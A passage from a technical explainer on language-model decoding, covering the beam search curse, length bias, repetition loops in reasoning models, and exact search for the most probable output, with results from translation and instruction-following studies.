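Best-of-N also differs from beam search in that it scores only complete texts, so an improbable first token doesn't rule a text out. Five samples from the toy translation model include the empty text 67% of the time, whereas beam search with a width of 2 never returns it.

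### Wider beams and worse translations

Before neural networks, translation systems relied on statistics about phrases, and widening the beam usually gave translations that were both more probable and better. But in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested neural systems on eight language pairs and found that, in almost every case, quality rose at first as the beam widened and then fell. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely translations match human ones. The best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech into English to about 30 for English into Romanian.

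A narrow beam helps. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), a beam width of 3 raised the average BLEU score from 20.66 with greedy decoding to 21.55. But *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that many researchers had seen translation quality fall at widths beyond 5 or 10, a problem it named the "beam search curse".

Koehn and Knowles attributed the drop in quality with wider beams mainly to shorter translations. Length normalisation moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 for most language pairs and improved the best score for five of the eight, but quality still dropped at larger widths.

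*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a more extreme test with a Russian–English system. Widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered BLEU by more than 20 points. With the wider beam, the translations had less than a third as many words as they should have had, and 37.3% were empty. Adding a tuned reward for each word raised BLEU at that width by 22 points, to 0.8 points above the uncorrected system with a beam of 10. The corrected system still did slightly worse at 1,000 than at its best width, so shortness explains most of the drop in this test, but perhaps not all of it.

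### Improbable tokens early in the text

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, offer a more general explanation. Across three text-generation tasks, they found that wider beams disproportionately returned texts with very improbable tokens near the start, followed by tokens that were much more probable given those early ones. These texts tended to get lower evaluation scores than less probable texts without this pattern.

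An example shows how a wide beam can return these texts. Suppose an ordinary translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.65, and a strange one has a first token with a probability of 0.001 followed by 20 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. The strange translation is about 4.5 times as probable (0.00082 compared with 0.00018), but it is less probable than the ordinary one through the first 16 tokens. A narrow beam fills up with ordinary beginnings and drops the strange one, while a beam of 1,000 may keep it until it becomes more probable than the others.

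An empty translation fits the same pattern. Ending the text at the first step is improbable, but there are then no later tokens to lower the translation's total probability. Cohen and Beck therefore see the bias towards short translations as one case of a broader problem.

They call a departure from the most probable next token a discrepancy, a term from heuristic search. When they barred beam search from making large discrepancies, wider beams no longer made the output worse. This is good evidence that the bad outputs enter the beam through very improbable tokens. It doesn't explain why a model gives these outputs a high total probability.

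### Beam search as exact search for something else

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, argue that beam search works well because it pursues a different goal from MAP decoding. They look for an objective whose exact solution is the text that beam search returns. Their general form is

maximise log p(y | x) − λR(y),

where R(y) is a penalty and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0, this is MAP decoding. For greedy decoding, the penalty is

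R(y) = Σₜ (uₜ(yₜ) − min uₜ)².

Here uₜ(yₜ) is the surprisal of the token at step t, and min uₜ is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step. The penalty is zero if every token is the most probable one at its step, and it grows quickly if the text contains a much less probable token. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ goes to infinity, the best text under this objective becomes the one that greedy search produces. For a beam of width k, they apply the same penalty to sets of k texts.

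In the "vielen Dank" example, the empty text has a penalty of 1.37, because "end" is 1.17 bits more surprising than "many" at the first step. "Thank you" has a penalty of 0.13 and "many thanks" has none. The best output under the objective is the empty text if λ is below about 0.07, "thank you" (the narrow beam's output) if λ is between 0.07 and 1.7, and "many thanks" (the greedy output) if λ is above 1.7.

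The theorem alone explains little, since a heavy enough penalty on every departure from greedy decoding is bound to produce greedy decoding. Moderate values of λ provide a more informative test. Meister and colleagues ran exact search on translation models with the greedy penalty added. As they increased λ, the translations improved from the poor quality of ordinary exact search to BLEU scores close to those of the best beam search. Exact search therefore did no harm once the objective penalised very surprising choices.

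Penalties of this kind also protected beam search. The following BLEU scores are for the first 1,000 sentences of a standard test set:

| Objective | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability only | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| Log-probability divided by length | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |
| Log-probability with added penalties (three variants) | 36.45–36.92 | 36.42–36.65 | 36.13–36.48 | 35.96–36.35 |

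Meister and colleagues connect these results to the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science. According to this hypothesis, speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence where grammar leaves a choice. For example, the word "that" is optional in "How big is the family that you cook for?" Without it, "you" both signals a new clause and begins its content, so it carries more information. Including "that" spreads this information over two words. A text that makes up for one very surprising token with many predictable ones is uneven in this sense, and beam search tends to discard such texts early. In the translation experiments, texts with more even surprisals also had higher BLEU scores.

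The same experiments give some reason to doubt that evenness itself is what matters. Two of the penalties measured evenness directly, one by the variance of the surprisals and the other by the differences in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, and these two worked least well. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because neither also penalises high surprisal. The successful penalties all do, so the results are equally consistent with Cohen and Beck's simpler account, in which large discrepancies make the output worse.

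Evenness can also go too far. A text that repeats one phrase forever has very even surprisals, all close to zero.

### Repetition in open-ended text

Such repetition is common when a decoder searches for probable continuations of a story or an article. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With a beam width of 32, it soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With widths of 64 or more, it ended the text immediately. In human text, by comparison, token probabilities rose and fell sharply.

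The cause is a feedback loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that GPT-2 gave to the next repetition, and this held for most of the phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones. Once each token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, another hundred tokens reduce the text's probability only to 37% of what it was. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that greedy decoding is especially vulnerable because it keeps only one partial text and has no alternative to switch to. The loop continues until the output reaches the length limit.

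A greedy text that loops until it reaches this limit never produces the end-of-sequence token, so it is incomplete and can't be the mode. Its poor quality is evidence against greedy decoding, but not direct evidence about the mode. GPT-2's immediate stops under wide beams are better evidence about the mode, because they are complete outputs that ranked above every other text the search found.

In these experiments, plain sampling avoided loops but drifted into nonsense. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together have a substantial probability at each step. They proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the k most probable tokens. In the "vielen Dank" example, top-p sampling with p = 0.8 allows only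 "many" and "thank" as first tokens, so it can never produce the empty text, which is the mode.

Repetition is less of a problem in translation than in story generation because the source sentence limits what the output can contain. This helps explain why narrow beams remained popular in translation after people generating stories had switched to sampling.

### Reasoning models that loop

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

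Every model looped at low temperature, and the loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time, while one with 32 billion from the same family looped 37% of the time. Harder problems also caused more loops. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

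OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of a larger model, QwQ-32B. At low temperature, it looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

They show one way this can happen with a small transformer that learns to find paths through a graph. In its training data, a walker at a junction takes the correct one of five branches with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the correct branch from the others, it splits the 0.7 equally and gives each branch 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most probable single move, even though moving forward has a total probability of 0.7. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the start repeatedly. It reached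 the goal in only 5.5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Greedy decoding went wrong in the earlier two-token example for a similar reason, because probability was split among many continuations.

Another version of the task did not have this difficulty, because all five branches were equally probable in training. But the model made small, persistent errors, so it tended to give the same branch the highest probability each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding kept revisiting that branch and reached the goal 44% of the time. At temperatures above zero, success rose to about 99%.

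Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" because it reduces looping without correcting what the model has learned. In a variant of the first task whose training data included some exploration of wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 reached the goal 72% of the time and took 67 tokens on average, compared with about 25 for a perfect learner. In the version with equal branches, changing the training data worked better. When the training walks slightly favoured branches they had not yet visited, greedy decoding stopped looping and always reached the goal. The graphs are far simpler than real mathematics, and Pipis and colleagues caution that other causes probably contribute to loops in real models.

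### Current practice

Developers of reasoning models now generally advise against greedy decoding and very low temperatures. According to Pipis and colleagues, the model pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on Hugging Face recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives the usual recommendation as a temperature between 0.6 and 1, citing DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI.

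Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. Earlier Gemini models often benefited from tuning the temperature. At the default setting, apart from any truncation, the decoder samples tokens with the probabilities the model assigns them and does nothing further to favour the most probable text.

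Some companies have gone further and removed the controls. Anthropic first limited developers to setting either temperature or top-p, but not both, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has either setting, or top-k. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same change for that model.

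Google deprecated the three settings with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to software documentation, dates the change to 21 July 2026. Both models ignore any values that developers supply for these settings, so developers can no longer request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. Future Gemini models will return an error instead of ignoring the values. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, that model also rejects custom penalties on repeated tokens, another common defence against loops. For more predictable output, Google advises developers to write explicit rules into the model's instructions.

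## What does exact search return when it is run on real models?

Beam search returns a probable text, but it can't show whether a more probable one exists. Exact search is guaranteed to find the most probable text, or mode. Pachet and Roy proved that finding the mode is NP-hard, so no exact algorithm is likely to be fast for every model and prompt. On many trained models, though, a simple one finishes in a reasonable time. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran it on a neural machine translation (NMT) system. For more than half of the test sentences, the most probable translation was the empty text.

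### Depth-first search with pruning

The algorithm works because adding tokens to a text never makes it more probable. Once the search has found a complete text with a probability of 0.2, it can prune (discard) any less probable partial text, together with all its continuations.

Stahlberg and Byrne first run an ordinary beam search and use the probability of its output as the bound that other texts must exceed. Their program then searches depth first, following one partial text as far as it can before going back to try another. Whenever it reaches a complete text more probable than the bound, that text's probability becomes the new bound. It always tries the end-of-sequence token first, because a short complete text may raise the bound early and save work later. When no partial text above the bound is left, the most probable complete text found is the mode.

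The toy model that translates "vielen Dank" shows how this works. Beam search with a width of 2 returned "thank you", so the bound starts at 0.189:

| Partial text | Its extensions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | end 0.200; "many" 0.450; "thank" 0.350 | The bound rises to 0.200 |
| "many" | end 0.113; "many thanks" 0.180; "many regards" 0.158 | All three fall below the bound |
| "thank" | "thank you" 0.315; all others at most 0.035 | Only "thank you" survives |
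| "thank you" | end 0.189; all others at most 0.063 | All fall below the bound |

The search returns the empty text, which has a probability of 0.200. It needs next-token probabilities for four partial texts, one fewer than the beam search, which missed the mode.

Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, use a different exact method, Dijkstra's algorithm. It keeps a queue of texts ordered by probability and repeatedly extends the most probable one. The first complete text to reach the front is the mode, because every text behind it is less probable and extending a text cannot make it more probable. In the toy example, this method examines the same four partial texts.

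### How long the search takes

In the worst case, the running time of exact search can grow as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length, according to *Best-First Beam Search* (2020). The actual running time depends largely on how probable the mode is. Once the search has found a mode with probability p, it needs to check at most 1/p partial texts of each length, because no more than 1/p of them can have a probability of at least p.

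A fairly probable empty text therefore speeds up the search, and requiring a longer output slows it down. Suppose the user of the toy model wants exactly four words. The most probable four-word translation is "thank you very much", with a probability of 0.063, so the search can no longer discard "many regards", which has a probability of 0.158. It must examine at least eight partial texts instead of four.

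The difference is much larger for real models. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) lists the log-probabilities a Chinese–English model gave to translations of a sentence about a steel company. The empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so at most 1,450 partial texts of any given length could be at least as probable. The most probable 12-token translation had a probability of about 1 in 3.2 million, which raises that limit to 3.2 million.

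### English into German

Stahlberg and Byrne tested a standard transformer on 2,169 English sentences from a news translation test set. They scored the German outputs with BLEU, which calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in a human reference translation, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares.

Suppose the reference is "the train leaves at nine tonight". The output "the train leaves at ten tonight" matches 5 of 6 single words, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 runs of four, so it scores 54 out of 100. The output "the train departs at nine tonight" is a better translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, so quirks in single sentences like these matter less.

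A system could get high shares by writing only a few words that are likely to match, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty. If the outputs contain c words in total and the references contain a larger number r, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c). Outputs half as long as the references keep 37% of their score, and outputs a quarter as long keep 5%. An empty output has no words that could fail to match, so it lowers the pooled score only through this penalty.

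The results were as follows. A search error is a case in which the decoder returns an output less probable than the mode.

| Decoder | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search never returned an empty translation, so every sentence whose mode is empty counts as a search error. These sentences account for 51.8 percentage points of the 57.7% search error rate, so most of the errors were failures to return output that no user would have wanted. Among the remaining sentences, beam search missed the mode only about one time in eight.

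Widening the beam to 100 made decoding ten times slower, and the search error rate was still 53.6%. As in the toy example, the empty text drops out of the beam at the first step.

The mode was empty for nearly all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Exact search therefore left a large share of the words untranslated, which helps to explain why it scored only 2.1 even though almost half of its outputs contained some text.

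Stahlberg and Byrne found the same problem in three other systems they had built for a translation competition. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences under a recurrent network, 41.2% under a convolutional network and 25.8% under a larger transformer. The larger transformer also translated best, scoring 31.7 BLEU with beam search. Better models may have fewer empty modes, but one in four is still far too many for a usable translation system.

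### Exact search with the length fixed

Excluding empty translations did not remove the model's bias toward short ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, many of the most probable translations that met this requirement were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

They next fixed the length completely. They abandoned any sentence whose search took more than a day on one processor, so the results cover only 48.3% of the test set. Beam search scored 37.0 on these sentences and 30.3 on the full set, so they were easier than average.

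| Decoder, on 48.3% of the test set | BLEU | Output length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search, any length | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact search, same length as beam output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search, same length as reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam search with length normalisation | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact search with length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |

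With the length fixed, exact search was at least as good as beam search. Without that restriction, it scored poorly mostly because its outputs were too short. At 74% of the right length, the brevity penalty leaves about 70% of the score, so without the penalty exact search would have scored about 39. Its words matched the references as well as those from beam search, although matching is also easier for short outputs.

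With length normalisation, exact search can't use one bound for all lengths, because adding a very probable token can raise a text's average log-probability. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore use a separate bound for each length. The search keeps a text of k tokens only if its total log-probability could still give it a better average than that of the beam search output.

They conclude from the normalised runs that length normalisation doesn't fix the underlying model, because exact search still scored below the best beam search. But the gap is only 0.6 BLEU, compared with almost 10 without normalisation, so nearly all of the loss on these sentences came from length. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for the harder half of the test set.

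### Other translation models

Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, ran exact search in six translation directions. They also tried a different output layer. Under softmax, two equally good next words can have a probability of at most 0.5 each. Stahlberg and Kumar's layer instead gives each token its own probability of being a valid next step, and several tokens can be close to 1 at once. They call the training method SCONES. These are the BLEU scores:

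| Direction | Softmax, beam search | Softmax, exact search | SCONES, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 39.6 | 23.7 | 39.1 |
| English to German | 39.4 | 15.6 | 37.2 |
| Finnish to English | 27.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| English to Finnish | 19.0 | 10.1 | 18.7 |
| Lithuanian to English | 26.9 | 14.2 | 25.6 |
| English to Lithuanian | 12.0 | 7.1 | 12.1 |

With softmax, exact search scored roughly 40% to 60% lower than beam search in every translation direction, a serious drop but a smaller one than the fall from 30.3 to 2.1 in the 2019 test. With SCONES, it scored only slightly lower. The SCONES result depends on a setting that controls how strongly training lowers the probability of every token except the one in the reference. The table uses a weak setting, and with a strong one, exact search again returned texts that were too short.

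The SCONES scores of all possible translations don't add up to 1, so the highest-scoring translation is not the mode of a probability distribution. The SCONES result is evidence that the same kind of network can rank good translations first, but not that an ordinary language model does.

Another change to the output layer keeps a proper probability distribution. In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) replace softmax with entmax, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero, as softmax cannot. If the end-of-sequence token gets zero at the first step, the model cannot produce an empty text. They report that this largely removes the problem of the empty text being the most probable translation.

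*Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) uses a test that takes less computation than exact search, checking only whether the empty text is more probable than the beam search output. With softmax, it was more probable for 7.5% of sentences in a German–English data set, 29.8% in an English–German one and 31.7% in an English–Russian one. With entmax and two similar functions, the rate was between 0% and 0.3%. This test can't identify the mode, since some other text might be more probable than both. But if the empty text isn't more probable than the beam search output, it can't be the mode unless beam search also returned it.

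### Tasks with few right answers

The same type of network behaves very differently when the task allows few correct outputs. Stahlberg and colleagues compared translation with grammar correction, using transformers with 121 million parameters for both. They measured how much freedom each task leaves by taking several human answers to the same input and counting the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to the length of the answers. Human translations differed from each other much more than human corrections did.

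None of the failures seen in translation appeared in grammar correction:

| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of wider beams on quality | Best at width 4, then a sharp drop | Levels off after width 10, with no drop |
| Search errors | More than 20% in every language pair, even at width 500 | None at widths above 10 |
| Sentences solved within 1,000 steps of exact search | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
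| Probability held by the most probable outputs | The top 1,000 rarely hold half | The top 10 hold more than half for about 75% of sentences in one test set |

In each step, the program computes next-token probabilities for one partial text. Some translations took 100,000 steps or more, but none took a million, so exact search found the most probable translation of every sentence.

The difference in computation fits the limit of 1/p. The model's top correction has an average probability of 0.4, and at most two partial texts of any given length can be that probable, so the search has very few to check. In grammar correction, the mode's high probability makes it both easy to find and likely to be a typical output.

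Stahlberg and colleagues also extended the algorithm to find the 100 most probable outputs. The only change is that the search discards a partial text when it becomes less probable than the hundredth-best complete text, rather than the best. This took fewer than 10,000 steps for almost all the grammar sentences. For German–English translation, a million steps were enough for about 90% of sentences.

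Within each task, among sentences of similar length, those on which people's answers differed more tended to have more search errors and take longer to search. The correlations were weak, between 0.18 and 0.24, so many individual sentences don't follow the pattern.

Forster and colleagues found an even clearer case in word inflection, where a model is given a word's dictionary form and a grammatical description and must produce the inflected word. Given the German "Bruder" (brother) and "genitive plural", it should produce "Brüder". There is nearly always one right answer. In tests on 90 languages, their transformer never had an empty mode. Greedy decoding missed the mode in fewer than 1% of cases, and beam search with a width of 10 never missed it. Exact search gave the right word 90.37% of the time, and greedy decoding 90.34%. On a German–English translation model tested for comparison,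 beam search with a width of 100 still missed the mode for 44.3% of sentences.

A badly trained model's mode can be empty even when the task has one right answer. Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of a hidden Markov model. Its mode was empty in 2% of cases overall, but in 8.7% for languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples. For Zarma, a West African language with 56 training examples, it was empty in 81%.

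### Stories and instructions

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search beyond translation, running it on a story model and on three models with 7 billion parameters each, about 60 times as many as Stahlberg and colleagues' translation models had.

Memory was the main obstacle. A transformer stores some numbers for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and a depth-first search would normally keep a full copy of these numbers for each partial text on its current path. When the path was hundreds of tokens deep, the copies didn't fit on one graphics processor. Yoshida and colleagues instead stored only the newest token's numbers at each point and rebuilt the full copy if the search came back to try a second branch. Most points never had a second branch, so this saved a great deal of memory with little extra computation.

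| Model | Task | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained further on short stories | Writing the last sentence of a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Answering instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Answering instructions | 7.7% |

LLaMA-7B is a general model that Meta trained only to predict text. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other groups trained further to follow instructions. All three answered the same 1,000 prompts. The modes of Alpaca and Guanaco were empty less often than LLaMA's, which isn't surprising, since the examples used to train them always contained a full reply. Perhaps more surprisingly, some of their modes were still empty.

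Someone who samples from these models would rarely see an empty reply, because its typical probability was about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B, 1 in 56,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco. The empty reply was often the mode only because every other individual reply was even less probable.

The large models also had bad modes that were not empty. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt, such as "guitar" in reply to a question about how to learn the guitar. Length normalisation would not reliably fix such cases, because a repeated prompt can be as long as a good answer.

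Many other modes were sensible. LLaMA-7B's mode was "Gmail" when the prompt asked for the name of Google's email service. Most of the prompts with non-empty modes for this model were factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts with empty modes were generally open-ended, such as requests for a travel plan or advice on getting fit. This matches the contrast between translation and grammar correction.

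Exact search doesn't correct a small model's factual errors, and some modes were fluent but false even when the question had one right answer. In one of Guanaco's modes, Daft Punk were still together, although the band had split up in 2021. When the prompt asked for the first British instrumental to top the American charts, the modes of both Alpaca and Guanaco named "Apache" by The Shadows, while the reference answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados. Alpaca's mode for a list of seven exotic fruits included durian and mangosteen twice each.

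### The best text of a given length

Yoshida and colleagues then looked for conditional modes, meaning the most probable outputs among those with a stated property. They chose length as the property and searched for the most probable text of exactly 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 tokens, among other lengths. One of the Chinese sentences reports that a bomb at a Thai tourist site killed four people:

| Required length | Most probable translation | Probability |
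|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 tokens | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The empty text is only about five times as probable as the full 12-token translation. The 12-token translation is nearly three times as probable as the most probable 10-token one, so the highest probability at a given length sometimes increases with length.

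For short source sentences, most conditional modes were fluent and accurate. Yoshida and colleagues scored the outputs for a larger set of sentences with BLEURT, a trained measure meant to compare meaning rather than wording. The ordinary modes scored 27.7, and the 12-token modes scored 47.9. BLEU also rose, but only from 0.5 to 5.8. Many references were longer than 12 tokens, so the outputs were often too short to score well.

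The exceptions come mostly from sentences too long to fit into 12 tokens. In a random sample of these, several conditional modes broke off mid-sentence, as in "Unsurprisingly, a dozen of their 34". For the sentence about the steel company, the best 10-token output was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title unrelated to steel. So a length limit that is too tight can itself produce a bad mode.

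The story model did better. Yoshida and colleagues printed the most probable ending at each of three lengths for ten randomly chosen stories, and judged all 30 endings to be grammatical and relevant. In another story, a girl who loves the night sky gets a telescope from her father. The most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope", exactly what the human author had written.

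These results show that good texts can rank just below an empty mode, but 12 tokens is about the length of a short sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne's runs at the reference length had no 12-token limit and also gave good translations, but the search finished on only half of the test set. Nobody has found the exact mode among texts of, say, 500 tokens, where repetition and other problems would have more room to appear.

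### Newer models

No one appears to have published exact modes on ordinary text for a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The largest models with known modes are LLaMA-7B and its two variants, all from 2023, and the story model is a version of GPT-2 from 2019. Yoshida and colleagues list model size and the restriction to English output among the main limitations of their work.

In the closest recent work, *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They cut the vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 and used depth-first search to find every complete grid with a probability above a fixed cut-off. The most probable grid the search returns is the mode, and if it returns none, the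 mode's probability is below the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 9%, at most 11 grids can qualify. Franzen and colleagues ran this search with the larger model on 400 puzzles, each in 16 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions, and it took 9 hours and 32 minutes, slightly less than greedy decoding. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5% raised the time to 81 hours and the share of puzzles with a correct grid among the candidates from 76.0% to 83.5%, so some correct answers were fairly improbable.

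The most probable grid was not always correct either. Franzen and colleagues allowed two guesses per puzzle. When they ranked the candidates by their highest probability in any one version of the puzzle, they solved 63.5%. For about one puzzle in eight, the search had found the correct grid, but this ranking placed at least two wrong ones above it. Multiplying each candidate's probabilities across 16 versions raised the share solved to 71.6%. The most probable grids were far better than empty translations, but the models had special training, and each puzzle usually has only one right answer.

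Two papers from 2026 use related methods, but neither finds an ordinary language model's most probable output. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* explores the most probable branches first, but only after removing every next token below a threshold. If ending the text immediately falls below that threshold, the search cannot return an empty reply. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* covers diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In each round, its method finds the most probable way to fill the gaps, subject to rules such as a required format. It then keeps only some of the proposed tokens and starts another round, so the finished text may not be the most probable one.

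Exact search may be harder on newer models than it was on LLaMA-7B. It was feasible there partly because the empty reply had a probability of around 1 in 9,000, so the search could discard any partial text less probable than that. Guanaco's typical empty reply was more than 40 times less probable. If further training makes empty replies rarer still, and no other short reply takes their place, the search has to examine many more partial texts before it can rule out a more probable reply. For a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, every complete text of the intended kind might be so improbable that the search would never finish.

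## Why can an accurate model have a bad mode?

When a prompt has tens of thousands of good answers, they share most of the probability and each gets very little. A bad text with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can then be the mode, even if nearly every sample from the model is good.

Researchers disagree about why a model's most probable output can be bad. Yoshida and colleagues blame noise in the training data, which even a perfect model would reproduce. Eikema and Aziz argue that translation models spread their probability so thinly across possible translations that the mode is close to arbitrary, and that looking for it never made sense. Others blame errors that remain in the model after training, particularly in the probability of ending a text too early.

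### Rare noise that is always worded the same way

A common fault in translation data is a "translation" that just copies the source sentence. Translators can word a sentence in many ways, but there is only one way to copy it, so all the probability of copying goes to a single text. Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors.

They show how little noise it takes with a simple model. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, all equally likely, and K bad ones, also equally likely. A share ε of the training examples is noise. A model that has learned this distribution perfectly gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/K. A bad answer is the mode if

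ε/K > (1 − ε)/N.

Multiplying both sides by NK gives εN > K − εK, so the condition is

ε > K/(N + K).

A very short sentence might have 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, in which case the mode is good unless more than a third of the data is noise. But an abstract for a scientific paper could easily have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, since 100 places with two equally good wordings are enough. If there are again 10 bad versions, the mode is bad once the noise exceeds a fraction 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. If one training example in a trillion were noise, each bad abstract would be about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any good one, yet sampling from the model would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

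The mode is bad if a distractor is more probable than the best good answer, whether or not the good answers are equally likely. In grammar correction, where the top correction has a probability of 0.4 on average, a distractor would need to be extremely common. LLaMA-7B's typical empty reply, with a probability of about 1 in 9,000, would be more probable than any good reply to a prompt with 14 independent two-way choices of wording. Guanaco's was 44 times less probable, but 19 such choices would be enough to make it the mode.

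Each extra choice halves the probability of the best answer, so the probability of the distractor would also have to fall exponentially with length to stay below it. Yoshida and colleagues found that it doesn't. In their Chinese–English model, the probability of the empty translation fell only moderately as sentences got longer, and the share of sentences with an empty mode rose. As reference answers got longer, the probability of an empty reply from the LLaMA models fell or stayed about the same, and empty modes again became more common.

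Other kinds of noise make samples worse without affecting the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A sample from a perfect model has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The mode has no errors because each word's most probable spelling is the correct one. A story can be misspelled in many ways, so no single misspelled version has much probability.

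*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) provides direct evidence that distractors can affect real models. It studied training data that contained copied source sentences. According to Eikema and Aziz, the copies led the model to give too much probability to copying, and wider beams returned copies more often.

If distractors are the problem, excluding them should make the most probable remaining texts good. The most probable translations of a fixed length fit this prediction, since they were mostly fluent and accurate. Yoshida and colleagues also tried a broader filter on LLaMA-7B. They trained a classifier to estimate from a partial reply whether the full reply would be good, and added its log-probability to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the result for 55.0% of prompts and ordinary beam search for 30.5%. This is weaker evidence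 because the classifier learned from a general measure of quality, so it did more than remove distractors.

Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the training data can't explain every bad mode. Their story model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on stories, gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, although those stories were much cleaner than translation data. They call this model error, and suspect that the extra training did not fully overwrite what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

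### Probability spread over too many translations

To see how much of the probability their 1,000 samples per sentence covered, Eikema and Aziz added up the probabilities of all the different translations. They worked with German, Nepali and Sinhala, each to and from English. Some test sentences came from the same sources as the training data, and others came from separate test sets. The ranges below are averages for the different translation directions:

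| | Same sources as training | German test set | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability covered by 1,000 samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

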